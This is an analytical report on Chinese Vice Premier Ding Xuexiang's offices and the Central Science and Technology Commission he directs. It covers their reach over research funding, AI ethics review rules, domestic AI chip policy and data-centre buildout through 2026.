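# Ding Xuexiang's role overseeing Chinese science and technology policy, including AI

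## Ding's offices and what the founding documents say

Ding Xuexiang is China's first-ranked vice premier, the senior deputy to Premier Li Qiang. He also ranks sixth among the seven men who lead the Chinese Communist Party, and he directs the party's Central Science and Technology Commission (CSTC), created in March 2023 to decide and coordinate science and technology policy. Together these posts involve him in much, but not all, of the state's work on artificial intelligence, through research priorities, economic planning, public money, universities and national laboratories. Outsiders see little of the work of the commission, which Goodrich (2024) calls "secretive" in *Reading the Tea Leaves on China’s New Central Science and Technology Commission*. Ding's formal powers are easier to establish than his use of them, though analysts still took more than a year to piece those powers together.

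### Party and government

China has parallel party and government hierarchies, and the party's is senior. Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics*, an online guide to the leadership, summarizes the arrangement as "the party decides policy, the state implements policy". The main decision-making body is the Politburo Standing Committee, the seven men mentioned above, who meet about once a week. Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, chairs the meetings and sets the agenda. The full Politburo, which had 24 members when the party chose it in October 2022, meets monthly.

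The State Council is the government's cabinet, led by the premier with the help of four vice premiers and a few state councillors. The ministries sit under it. Only Li Qiang and Ding belong to both the State Council and the Standing Committee; the other three vice premiers sit one level down, in the Politburo. Ding therefore helps both to make the party's decisions and to carry them out, a much larger role than the title "vice premier" suggests.

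To implement party directives, the State Council interprets them, drafts laws, and writes budgets and development plans. Brookings' *China's new State Council* (2023) credits it with some leeway, especially on the economy, but Xi has been narrowing that leeway for years. In March 2023 the State Council rewrote its working rules, adding clauses that commit it to following the party's instructions closely and dropping provisions on transparency. "Now it is a clear pyramid with the party on top," the Singapore-based scholar Alfred Wu told Zheng in *New work rules for China's State Council*. If that is right, Ding's party offices should matter more than his government office.

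### From a materials institute to Xi's office

Ding studied mechanical engineering, graduated in 1982 and spent the next 17 years at the Shanghai Research Institute of Materials, which he ended up running. In 1999 he became deputy director of the city's science and technology commission. MacroPolo's *The Technocracy* (2024), an analysis from a think tank on China's economy, describes him on this basis as the party's highest-ranking technocrat. The label is fair but a little generous, because his inside knowledge is of how a state research institute runs. He started at the institute as a researcher, but by 1988 he headed its general office and its propaganda department, and he earned his master's degree through part-time study at a school of management.

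Ding was Xi's top political secretary in 2007, when Xi was party secretary of Shanghai. He followed Xi to Beijing, ran the general secretary's office from 2013, and from 2017 to 2023 also headed the General Office, the party leadership's administrative centre. China's legislature elected him vice premier on 12 March 2023. Asia Society points out that he had never led a province or held a central government post before then, and Brookings noted his thin record in economic affairs, which the first-ranked vice premier traditionally handles. Caixin's *China Concludes Central Government Reshuffle With New Vice Premiers, State Councilors* (2023) lists him as the top-ranked of four vice premiers, all nominated by Li Qiang.

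### The March 2023 reform plan

The CSTC owes its existence to one article in a wider plan for reorganising party and state, which the party's Central Committee and the State Council issued that same month. An English version is available in CSET's *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions*, a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Under the article, the commission is to:

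- coordinate the building of the national innovation system and the reform of the science and technology system;
- study and deliberate on major national strategies, plans and policies for science and technology;
- coordinate the resolution of major "strategic, directional, and overall issues" in the field;
- determine national strategic tasks and major research projects;
- coordinate the layout of "strategic S&T forces" such as national laboratories;
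- coordinate the integration of military and civilian science and technology.

Four of the six powers are to coordinate, and one is to deliberate. Only the power to "determine" strategic tasks and major research projects is plainly a power to choose. Still, the article makes the CSTC a "decision-making and coordinating body" of the Central Committee, so a ministry could hardly treat its coordination as optional.

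The article does not mention AI, chips, data centres or the regulation of technology products. AI falls under the commission mainly as a field of research, because the leadership treats it as strategic (Xi's report to the 2022 party congress listed it among new growth drivers). A rule about what a chatbot may tell its users is much harder to fit under any of the six headings.

The founding documents don't mention funding either. MacroPolo argues that the CSTC can "execute policy and allocate funding" and that this is "where the real power lies". That may well be true in practice, but it goes beyond the documents' wording. On paper, any control the commission has over funding is indirect, through the choice of projects and the ministry that serves it.

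That ministry is the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), which is an unusual arrangement. The same plan set up a Central Financial Commission with its own office in the party apparatus, while the CSTC got an existing government ministry as its executive body. MOST also lost much of its old work. Planning for how science should serve economic development went to the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the State Council's economic planning agency, and responsibility for high-tech industry went to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT).

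Analysts disagree about whether this left MOST weaker or stronger. CSET lists "a weakened Ministry of Science and Technology" among the plan's highlights. Asia Society's *Technology* (2024), the technology policy chapter of its guide, describes MOST as becoming more influential as host of the commission's office. MacroPolo goes further, predicting that other agencies will treat anything the ministry issues as the will of the Standing Committee, which should spare it the trouble earlier coordinating groups had in directing agencies of roughly equal rank. These views can be reconciled, since MOST does less than it did but draws authority for its remaining work from Ding and the Standing Committee. That authority lasts as long as other ministries believe that they support what MOST does.

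Under the same article, the National Science and Technology Advisory Commission, which the party convened in 2019 to advise the top leadership, remains in place and now reports to the CSTC. The National Science and Technology Ethics Commission had been a decision-making and coordinating body of the State Council. Under the plan, it becomes an "academic and professional expert committee" led by the CSTC. This is probably the most relevant line in the text for AI safety, because it puts the state's main research ethics body in Ding's chain of command while reducing it from a decision-maker to a panel of experts.

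Finally, the plan abolished four leading groups, the ad hoc committees through which Chinese leaders coordinate ministries. They dealt with:

- the construction of national laboratories;
- science and technology in general;
- structural reform and the innovation system;
- the medium- to long-term science plan.

The general group belonged to the State Council, and Premier Li Keqiang chaired it under the previous cabinet, according to Fairbank Center's *China's Economic Governance*. His deputy was Vice Premier Liu He, also the country's chief trade negotiator. Leng, in *New big role for trade war negotiator Liu He on tech panel*, took Liu's appointment as evidence of technology's growing importance. In 2023 the coordinating body moved up from the cabinet to the party, but its new chair ranked sixth in the leadership, whereas Li had ranked second.

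### How Ding's directorship came out

The plan named no director. In May 2023, Emerald Expert Briefings' *Reform will streamline science and technology in China* (2023) predicted that Xi would probably chair the commission personally. This was a sensible guess, since Xi chaired the party's commissions on reform and on military-civil fusion, and had long chaired the one on cyberspace.

On 25 June 2024, Ding spoke to China's leading scientists in Beijing. The official summary from the state news agency Xinhua, *Senior Chinese official urges promotion of sci-tech advancement* (2024), introduced him as "director of China's central science and technology commission". The commission was by then 15 months old, and Zheng wrote in *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology* that its leadership had been "unknown until now".

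Some online biographies date the directorship to 12 March 2023, but no known official source supports that. The earliest known official use of the title is in the June 2024 summary, which does not give a date of appointment. Ding became vice premier on 12 March 2023, and biographers probably used the same date for the directorship.

Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official urges promotion of sci-tech advancements* (2025) and *Senior Chinese official urges steady, sustained sci-tech progress* (2026), both on January speeches, repeat the title. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses implementation of sci-tech policies for greater self-reliance* (2026), on a July speech to the two national academies, omits it and identifies Ding only as vice premier and Standing Committee member. The omission seems to reflect the occasion rather than a demotion. All three uses of the title come from national science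 and technology conferences, whereas the academies fall under him as vice premier.

Xi also gave other officials jobs he might have kept for himself. Cai and Zhuang reported in *Chinese Premier Li Qiang picked to head finance commission* that Li took the new finance commission, becoming the first official to lead a top party body of the kind Xi would normally chair. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, took over cyberspace. Neil Thomas of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Zheng that Ding's appointment suggested Xi felt more politically secure than in his first two terms. Another possible explanation, less flattering to Ding, is that Xi kept the reform commission, arguably the most influential policymaking body, and handed over narrower ones.

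### The vice premier's portfolio

The State Council does not routinely announce which vice premier supervises what, so analysts infer it from the vice premiers' public appearances. South China Morning Post's *Vice-premiers' activities in past week may shed light on division of labour* used this method in 2013, in the first days of Li Keqiang's cabinet, when Vice Premier Zhang Gaoli had just toured 10 of the 25 ministries and ministry-level agencies, including the NDRC and the finance ministry. For Ding, analysts could start with his predecessor's duties and check them against his own appearances. His economic duties were clear early, but according to Zheng, his role as the cabinet's lead on science became apparent only some months after he took office.

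According to Asia Society, Ding inherited responsibility for development and reform (the NDRC), public finance, taxation and the environment from his predecessor, Han Zheng. Asia Society also lists education, science and technology, intellectual property, the national academies of sciences and engineering, and the national association for scientists among his responsibilities. In earlier governments, the science assignments went to vice premiers or to state councillors, who rank lower.

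Ding's oversight of both MOST and the NDRC matters for AI. The NDRC writes the five-year plans, shapes policy for high-tech industries and manages the National Data Administration, which plans the country's data infrastructure. In 2023, economic planning for science moved from MOST to the NDRC, which kept it within Ding's portfolio. Ding may also have a military role. Under the arrangement Asia Society describes, the first-ranked vice premier is a deputy director of the military-civil fusion commission and heads its office. That would put Ding on both of the party bodies charged with bringing civilian technology into the armed forces.

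Although Ding supervises ministries, their ministers run them, and Li Qiang is ultimately responsible for the State Council's decisions. Unlike his predecessor Han Zheng, Ding is not a deputy director of Xi's reform commission. Asia Society reads this as a sign that Ding and the State Council may have a smaller role in economic policy than their predecessors did.

### Who holds the other offices

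At least four other leaders have formal claims on AI policy. The table follows Asia Society's account of mid-2024.

| Leader | Office | Bearing on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping (ranked 1st) | General secretary; chairs the reform and military-civil fusion commissions | Can settle any question he chooses to take up |
| Li Qiang (2nd) | Premier | Responsible for all State Council agencies, Ding's included |
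| Cai Qi (5th) | Director of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission | The commission's office usually leads on rules for chatbots, deepfakes and recommendation algorithms |
| Ding Xuexiang (6th) | First-ranked vice premier; director of the CSTC | Research priorities, national laboratories, planning, finance, education |
| Zhang Guoqing (Politburo) | Vice premier for industry | MIIT, state-owned enterprises, market regulation |

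Cai therefore holds the leading office for the rules that AI products must meet before the Chinese public can use them, and he ranks one place above Ding. Responsibility for chips is less clear. MIIT houses the office of the State Council's leading group on integrated circuits, and Asia Society infers from public records that Zhang heads the group. But the state's main semiconductor fund, of roughly $45 billion, has two managers: MIIT, which Zhang supervises, and the finance ministry, which is in Ding's portfolio and is also the fund's largest investor. These formal roles don't show whether Zhang or Ding has more say over chips.

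Li, Ding and Zhang were all still in post in May 2026, according to the online list of leaders kept by China's State Council. In October 2026 the Central Committee set the next party congress for the second half of 2027, and Xi is likely to secure a fourth term there, according to *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress* (Loo, 2026). The congress renews the party's top bodies, and government posts normally follow at the legislature's session the next spring. Asia Society reports a rumour that Ding will succeed Li Qiang, who turns 68, the traditional retirement age for the Politburo, in July 2027. It treats the rumour with caution because Xi has waived the age norm for others and Ding has yet to prove himself as an economic leader. Ding is guaranteed to keep his present set of offices for only about a year.

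Under the founding documents, Ding may use that time to choose strategic research projects, direct a ministry through the commission and lead the ethics body. The documents contain almost nothing about how he does this. The article on the CSTC doesn't include a member list, meeting schedule, voting rule or budget. Asia Society could only call it likely that Li Qiang, Wang Huning and Cai Qi were deputies there, and that guess now looks odd because it would rank the premier below his own vice premier. The text also doesn't indicate whether the commission settles matters itself or refines decisions Xi has already made.

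## What the commission is known to have decided

The CSTC publishes almost nothing about its own work. State media credit it with improving how China governs science but give few details, so outsiders rely on incidental mentions of the commission in notices from ministries and local governments. Goodrich, a fellow at the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, gathered these mentions in September 2024. Jackson Martin's analysis for MacroPolo followed in December. Their findings suggest that the commission is active and fairly powerful in research funding. Evidence of its role in AI is much thinner, and the best of it concerns research ethics.

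### Meetings, members and approvals

The commission first met in July 2023. By January 2024 it had met at least three times, according to a Beijing city government report that Goodrich found. He infers from this and from provincial notices that it meets about once a quarter, much like Xi's reform commission. That is plausible, but the Beijing count covers only the first six months or so, when a new body has the most to set up.

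The Ministry of Natural Resources has disclosed that it has a seat on the commission, and Goodrich thinks ministers from the other main science-related ministries very likely have seats too. He also found signs of a smaller standing committee, which would let the commission do some business without a full meeting.

The commission's office in MOST, which the minister is thought to run, handles day-to-day work. The office sends commission members and ministries reports on scientific developments in China and abroad, and can approve new laboratories. Ministry staff may therefore have made some of the decisions that officials attribute to the CSTC, with little involvement from Ding.

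The table lists the main approvals and plans that Goodrich traced.

| Subject | The CSTC's part | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory in Xinjiang for extracting very deep oil, 2023 | Its office approved the laboratory | Not named |
| National "megaproject" on deep-earth exploration and mining | Reviewed and approved it | China's Geological Survey |
| General plan for regional innovation, November 2023 | Issued it | A Xi'an city news outlet |
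| Innovation zones in Beijing and Shanghai | Reviewed and approved the cities' plans | Local governments |
| Rules on central funds for local science | Reviewed and approved them | Ministry of Finance |

The November 2023 plan would make Beijing, Shanghai and the Greater Bay Area in Guangdong international innovation cities, and Chengdu-Chongqing, Wuhan and Xi'an regional centres. The commission has also tried to tighten central control over the approval and siting of national laboratories and several kinds of innovation centre. Goodrich thinks it probably approved a second new megaproject, on smart electricity grids, because it had approved the one on the deep earth, but he cites no document that confirms this.

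The list includes only what officials felt free to disclose, so it doesn't show that the commission cares mostly about mining and city planning. A geological survey or a city government has good reason to advertise its backing from the top, but a laboratory working on military electronics would want to keep quiet. Officials would feel least free to disclose work on subjects such as AI and chips.

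The 2023 reform plan required provinces to set up their own equivalents of the commission, and Goodrich examined nearly half a dozen of their meetings. The members talked mostly about "bottleneck" technologies, those for which China depends on foreigners, and about strengthening the party's leadership of science. They also wanted funding, laboratories, state-owned companies and universities to be better coordinated, and they repeated Xi's slogans on research. Goodrich reasons that the provincial commissions probably mirror the national one. That may be true, but provincial officials repeat central slogans at most meetings, so this is weak evidence of what Ding's commission discusses.

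### From approval to money

The clearest example of the commission's influence on spending involves money that the central government sets aside for science in the provinces. The process had three steps:

1. The CSTC reviewed and approved a set of rules for managing the funds.
2. The Ministry of Finance published the rules as a regulation and described them as a major effort by the CSTC.
3. Officials now use the regulation in allocating the money.

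The commission thus approved the terms of every grant under the scheme, though it may not choose who gets one. It isn't known whether the CSTC demanded changes or simply passed the ministry's draft, so it's unclear how much power its approval represents.

MacroPolo found a second route, through the National Key R&D Program, a set of centrally funded research projects that various agencies manage. Acting through MOST, the commission got three of those agencies (MIIT, the environment ministry and the Chinese Academy of Engineering) to adopt new guidelines that emphasise its oversight. The transport ministry was drafting similar rules so that its projects would stay eligible for central money. According to an MIIT document that Goodrich cites, the CSTC's office and the finance ministry review the programme periodically, and ministries report on their projects twice a year. Goodrich and MacroPolo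 may well be relying on the same MIIT rules, so their accounts shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

MIIT's new guidelines are the best available evidence that the CSTC extends Ding's reach beyond the agencies he supervises in government. MIIT belongs to Zhang Guoqing's portfolio. Ding already supervises the other two bodies, the environment ministry and the Academy of Engineering, as vice premier, and could have pressed them to change their rules without the commission.

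MacroPolo bases its view that the commission has real power over funds mainly on these guidelines. It concludes that researchers who want public money must now fit their projects to the commission's goals. It compares MOST to a stronger version of the White House's science office, with the CSTC setting the agenda above it. It argues that the commission's goals will depend largely on Ding himself. Since the commission doesn't publish them, MacroPolo looks for clues in his inspection tours of companies, universities and laboratories, which took him to five provinces in six months. It infers that he sees companies as central to technological breakthroughs. The inference is reasonable, although official tours are planned partly for show.

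Goodrich agrees that the commission plays a major part in spending, but he is more careful about the limits of the evidence. He could not establish:

- who all the members are;
- whether the commission manages large scientific facilities, which still seem to belong to the NDRC;
- what part it plays in overseeing military research;
- how it is helping China respond to American export controls, or which technologies worry it most.

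Goodrich's caution fits the evidence better. The known documents show the commission approving rules, choosing some large projects and checking on results, but none shows it dividing up a budget. MacroPolo also cautions that earlier science bodies struggled to get enough ministries, laboratories and companies to work toward the same goals, and that the CSTC may struggle too. The uncertainty over scientific facilities matters less for Ding than for the commission, because he supervises the NDRC anyway.

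### The search for a link to AI

In 2024 Goodrich found "almost no public reference" to the CSTC in connection with AI or semiconductors, though he was nearly certain it was working on both in private. The public evidence is only a little better two years later. Other bodies issued the most prominent AI policies of 2025 and 2026.

The State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025) is the founding document of "AI Plus", the government's programme for spreading AI through the economy and public services. Its goals include getting more than 70% of potential users to adopt AI devices, agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. In October 2026 the party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued a broader document on economic development. Its passage on AI, quoted in Yicai's *中共中央、国务院：全面实施“人工智能+”行动* (2026), covers computing power, algorithms and data, and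 calls for a system of technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI safe and controllable.

The officials who present AI policy in public also usually do so under other titles. Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026) reported that Premier Li Qiang led a State Council study session on AI in February 2026. Yin Hejun, who heads the CSTC's office, discussed plans for AI in 2026–30 as minister of science and technology, at a press conference covered in *China to strengthen the development of AI technologies* (Li, 2025).

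None of this rules out a large role for the commission. Its job under its founding article is to deliberate on major plans, and the Central Committee could easily issue the results in its own name. But nobody has said publicly that this happened with AI Plus.

The case is somewhat stronger for research funding. In May 2025 the National Key R&D Program invited applications for projects that use AI in scientific research, according to NYU Shanghai's *2025 AI-Driven Scientific Research Projects under the National Key R&D Program* (2025). If MacroPolo is right about the programme as a whole, the commission oversees these projects. The project office for China's national AI megaproject opened applications for the first batch of 2025 projects that November, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Application guidelines released for first-batch 2025 projects under China's AI initiative*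 (2025). The commission probably has a say in this megaproject too, because it approved the deep-earth megaproject and has the formal power to determine major research projects.

Both links are inferences from how the commission treats research in general, and neither is a known decision about AI. A notice crediting the CSTC with an AI laboratory could still appear, since Goodrich learned most of what he knows from scattered disclosures of that kind.

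### Ethics review

One CSTC decision that covers AI is on record, from the commission's first months. In September 2023, ten bodies led by the Ministry of Science and Technology issued trial rules for the ethical review of research, which took effect that December. According to the ministry's cover notice, *关于印发《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的通知* (2023), the CSTC had approved the rules. One of the ten bodies was the science and technology commission of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. This is a rare public sign of the CSTC and the military working on the same document, but it does not show who oversees weapons research.

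The rules apply to universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies. Those that work on AI in ethically sensitive areas must each have an ethics committee of at least seven people, including some from outside the organisation. The project leader submits a plan and a risk assessment, and the committee normally decides within 30 days. Approval requires a two-thirds majority of the members present. The committee then checks on the project at least once a year in most cases, and can suspend or stop it.

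Work on a special list also needs a second review, by a panel of at least five experts that a provincial authority or national ministry convenes. Three of the seven items on the list concern AI or closely related systems:

- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithms and applications able to mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes;
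- highly autonomous decision-making systems used where safety or health is at risk.

A newer set of rules covers only AI. Ten bodies, led this time by MIIT, issued it in a notice dated 20 March 2026, and the government made it public in early April. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* lists the other nine: MOST, the NDRC, the ministries of education and agriculture, the health commission, the central bank, the Cyberspace Administration, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the national association for scientists. The military body that signed in 2023 was not among them.

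Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* contains an English translation of the new rules. They keep the two-stage review and still list the same three kinds of AI work for a second opinion. Reviewers must consider human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. To assess controllability, they check whether a system keeps working in extreme conditions, whether users can intervene while it runs, and whether its developers have plans for monitoring and emergencies. The rules set no threshold for a model's capabilities or the amount of compute used to train it.

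An earlier draft, which CSET translated, required developers to assess the risks of intended use and of "misuse, and abuse". The final text refers only to expected applications, which is a significant narrowing for anyone worried about criminals or terrorists using a powerful model.

The first and often only reviewer is a committee that the developer appoints. Geopolitechs likens the oversight to the regulation of medicines, which is apt for the continuing checks but otherwise too strong. There are no new penalties, and violations fall under existing laws. In May 2026 MIIT began a pilot programme to work out how review should operate in practice, starting in provinces that host national AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

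The 2026 rules give MOST overall guidance of research ethics and make MIIT responsible for AI. The cover notice, translated in GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments*, doesn't mention approval by the CSTC, though the commission may have approved the rules anyway. Either way, a ministry outside Ding's portfolio now leads on AI ethics, whereas in 2023 the ministry that serves his commission did. MOST keeps the national platform on which organisations must register their ethics committees and any AI projects on the special list.

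The National Science and Technology Ethics Commission, which reports to the CSTC, has only a small role. Under the 2023 rules, MOST is to seek its professional and academic advice on important matters. The 2026 rules don't mention it. Its main known work on AI comes from a subcommittee that writes guidelines for particular technologies. One set covers brain-computer interfaces, devices that connect the brain to a machine. In its introduction to *Ethics Guidelines for Brain-Computer Interface Research*, CSET describes the principles as non-binding and notes that they urge moderation, especially in enhancing healthy people's abilities.

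Another set of ethics guidelines, on self-driving technology, came out through MOST in July 2025. It covers everything from emergency assistance to full automation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Technology released Guidelines on Ethics for Driving Automation*. Gong Ke, a member of the subcommittee, told Wang (2025), in *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation*, that developers must take full account of the public's values and ethical concerns.

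Many AI products may not need even the second review. The 2026 rules let organisations skip it if an AI activity already needs registration or approval under the regulations on generative AI, deepfakes or recommendation algorithms, and if those procedures include ethical requirements. Cai Qi's commission, rather than Ding's, is mainly responsible for those regulations.

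## Reports of Ding's part in AI chips and computing

There is almost no public evidence of the CSTC's involvement in chip policy, but journalists and industry analysts have reported a good deal about its director, Ding. They report that he leads the effort to replace American AI chips with Chinese ones and presses reluctant companies to switch. Much of this reporting relies on anonymous sources, and it is often unclear which of his posts he was acting in.

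### The chip shortage

Companies train leading AI models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs the best ones. In October 2022 the United States imposed broad controls on selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia designed weaker chips that it could still sell there, and the US government kept tightening the rules, according to Fortune's *Nvidia shares drop China bans purchases while domestic tech shares soar* (2025). The main Chinese alternative is Huawei's Ascend line.

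The research group Epoch AI estimates that the two companies will produce the following in 2026.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Their total computing power, measured in Nvidia H100 chips | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's, because it makes fewer chips and each one is weaker. Its most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. These comparisons use theoretical performance, and Huawei's less mature software probably makes the real gap wider.

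The tightest constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to the processor. Huawei's best chip of 2025 used memory from South Korea and processor parts from TSMC in Taiwan, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign parts to run out in 2026. If Huawei has only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the export controls, adds that the controls have kept SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, on an older manufacturing process.

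### Huawei's private briefing

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal published an investigation into Ding's part in closing this gap. According to the version in The Currency, an Irish business publication, Huawei gave Ding a closed-door briefing on its latest AI chips in the summer of 2025. The company presented a plan for rivalling Nvidia and said that China could be self-sufficient in some critical areas of AI within three years. According to the Journal, Ding also warned that those who resisted domestic chips were traitors.

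Huawei's forecast was partly a sales pitch, since the company stood to gain most from a policy of buying Chinese. The forecast was also easier to meet than it sounds, because a country can stop buying foreign chips and still have far too few of its own, and the phrase "some critical areas" lets Huawei choose which areas count.

The reported warning matters more for judging Ding's authority. If it is accurate, he treated a company's choice of supplier as a question of loyalty, and an executive would find that hard to ignore whatever the written rules allowed. No official readout would include such a remark. Outsiders can't check the exact words, though, and one remark doesn't show what happened to companies that kept buying from Nvidia.

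State media left a lot out of their reports on a later visit to Huawei. On 8 May 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV showed Ding with Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, in the company's chip research laboratory in Shanghai. This was the laboratory's public debut, according to TrendForce's *Huawei’s Chip Fundamental Technology Research Lab Featured on CCTV News Broadcast* (2026). Central News Agency's *Ding Xuexiang Investigates Huawei Chip Basic Technology Laboratory* (2026) noted that CCTV did not disclose what the two men discussed. The English readout of the same tour, Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier calls for enhanced basic research, original innovation* (2026), didn't name Huawei and mentioned only that Ding had encouraged "leading tech companies" to make original breakthroughs.

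The Next Web's *Beijing put Huawei’s secret chip lab on national TV* (2026) interprets the broadcast as a message to President Trump's delegation, which was about to arrive in Beijing. The timing fits, but Ding's tour of universities, laboratories and companies could also have been a routine follow-up to the symposium on basic research that Xi held on 30 April.

### The secret lithography machine

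Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) described a more ambitious project to build a Chinese version of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and it told Reuters that it had never sold one to a customer in China. According to two people with knowledge of the project, a team of former ASML engineers completed a prototype in a Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025.

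The machine filled nearly a whole factory floor and generated the right kind of light, but had not yet produced a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. They said recruits worked under false names and Huawei coordinated a network of companies and research institutes involving thousands of engineers. One said Ren briefs senior leaders on progress.

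Reuters does not attribute anything about Ding to these people. It says separately that the project falls under a semiconductor strategy that "state media has identified as being run by" him, but it doesn't name the state media report. No state media report putting him in charge of a chip strategy is known.

The nearest match is Xinhua's coverage of Ding as director of the CSTC. Zheng reported that in his June 2024 speech to scientists, Ding called for a nationwide effort to break through major bottlenecks. A month earlier he had toured Piotech, a chip equipment maker in Shenyang, but Xinhua listed it among several companies and laboratories he visited that week. Reuters may have seen a report that others have missed, or it may have assumed that Ding's post at the commission included responsibility for the chip strategy. That would be a reasonable guess, but state media are not known to have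 said so.

American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an article on the Chinese chip industry, cites the Reuters story as an example of media reports that are "not wholly reliable" and criticizes it for being full of false names and secure entry systems. The criticism of these spy-novel details is fair, but it doesn't refute the claim that a prototype exists. Even if every detail is right, the story is good evidence of a state project but poor evidence of Ding's role in it.

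### Which office is he using?

American Affairs gives the clearest account of how Ding might run chip policy. It calls him the most senior official responsible for the industry and names two NDRC vice ministers as the other key figures. Xiangli Bin oversees the NDRC's semiconductor team, and Huang Ru oversees a newer AI group. Together with Huawei, they form one camp. The other camp, MIIT and the state semiconductor fund (the "Big Fund"), supports a wider range of companies and worries that Huawei has too much influence.

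According to the article, Ding's camp has been gaining influence. "Ding's office" was slow to issue directives at first, and observers wondered whether it could get MIIT to comply. By 2026 it had become the de facto coordinating centre for chip policy. In late 2025 the government launched a venture capital fund under the NDRC that is meant to mobilise up to 1 trillion yuan for chips, AI and other "hard tech", compared with 344 billion yuan in the Big Fund's current phase. If the article is right, Ding has more say over chips than Zhang Guoqing, the vice premier who supervises MIIT, although Zhang appears to hold the formal title.

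American Affairs writes that Ding's office was formally established in 2025, but the CSTC and its office in MOST date from 2023. The article may be describing a new body for chips, or the point at which an existing one became important. It also says that many of the main policies were under way before the office was fully running, so Ding may have inherited much of the strategy that analysts now credit to him.

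The best-documented route is through the State Council. On 22 May 2026 the NDRC's spokesman, Li Chao, said that the agency was guiding developers of Chinese models to do more to adapt them to Chinese chips, according to the trade digest *网信产业动态周报* (2026). This is public policy from an agency in Ding's portfolio, and he would not have needed the CSTC for it. But the CSTC could have decided the policy first and left the NDRC to announce it.

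Ding may also have been acting on Xi's orders. The Journal describes him as acting "with Xi's blessing", and American Affairs traces support for Huawei through the NDRC and Ding to Xi. "Blessing" could mean that Xi gave an order or that he approved something Ding proposed. There is a precedent for a personal assignment. In 2021, people with knowledge of the matter told Bloomberg that Xi had picked Vice Premier Liu He to lead work on a new generation of chips (*Xi Jinping taps top lieutenant to lead third-generation chip development*). Such an assignment wouldn't need a title or a published document, and Xi could end it whenever he wanted.

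### The computing tour of May 2026

Ding's interest in computing is much better documented than his role in chips. In mid-May 2026, shortly after the Huawei visit, he toured data centres and energy companies in Beijing, Hebei and Inner Mongolia. Xinhua's *Chinese vice-premier calls for accelerating national integrated computing network* (2026) reported that he wanted scattered computing capacity joined into one national network so that operators could match supply with demand. He also called for better coordination between data centres and power supply, and for stronger security across infrastructure, models, data and networks.

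Inner Mongolia has plenty of wind and solar power. *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026), by Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, puts the region's planned investment in computing at 731.1 billion yuan, about $100 billion. Projects already running account for only 7.46% of that. Regional plans on this scale often shrink, and the central government has repeatedly warned local officials against building wasteful, low-quality data centres.

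Trivium doubts that the plan relies on Nvidia. If it doesn't, the region would need a huge supply of Chinese chips. Ding, a member of the Standing Committee, told his hosts that domestic hardware and software must go from "usable" to "highly effective" as soon as possible, publicly acknowledging that they weren't good enough yet.

Huawei has a large data centre near Hohhot, the regional capital. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* estimated its capacity in August 2026 at 81,000 H100 equivalents, about a tenth of what Huawei will produce this year. Ding visited computing facilities in the area, but the readout doesn't name their operators.

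### Should companies have to use Chinese chips?

The government has pushed companies towards domestic chips. In 2025 it urged AI developers to buy them while reviewing the security of Nvidia's processors, according to *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*. That September it banned purchases of a chip Nvidia had designed for China. It also ordered new state-funded data centres to use domestic chips, according to *China’s AI Chip Industry Takes Root*, which cites a Reuters report from November 2025. It is not known how many of these steps Ding ordered or approved.

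The argument intensified over the H200, an Nvidia chip that Washington agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy. Nvidia restarted production in March 2026 after receiving Chinese orders, but by late April it had sold none to China, according to the US commerce secretary. The day after Ding gave a speech in Fuzhou on AI self-reliance, Trivium China's *Beijing to pursue AI self-reliance at all costs* (2026) called keeping the H200 out "a huge mistake".

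Trivium argues that chipmakers need prosperous customers. Chinese AI labs earn about a hundredth of what their American rivals do, partly because they lack the computing power to serve more users. Without Nvidia's chips, they grow more slowly and have less to spend on Huawei's. Trivium concludes that China cannot build an AI chip industry "by starving its only customers".

Epoch AI's estimates strengthen this objection. A shortage of memory, rather than of buyers, limits Huawei's output in 2026. Huawei could probably have sold nearly everything it made even if Chinese labs had also bought H200s, so the policy deprived the labs of a great deal of computing power and brought Huawei few extra sales this year.

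Reports differ on who kept the chips out. The Next Web reported that Beijing had told customs officials to restrict imports, while the state-run Global Times blamed Nvidia's demand for non-refundable payment in advance. Both may have played a part. The chips still weren't moving in September, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

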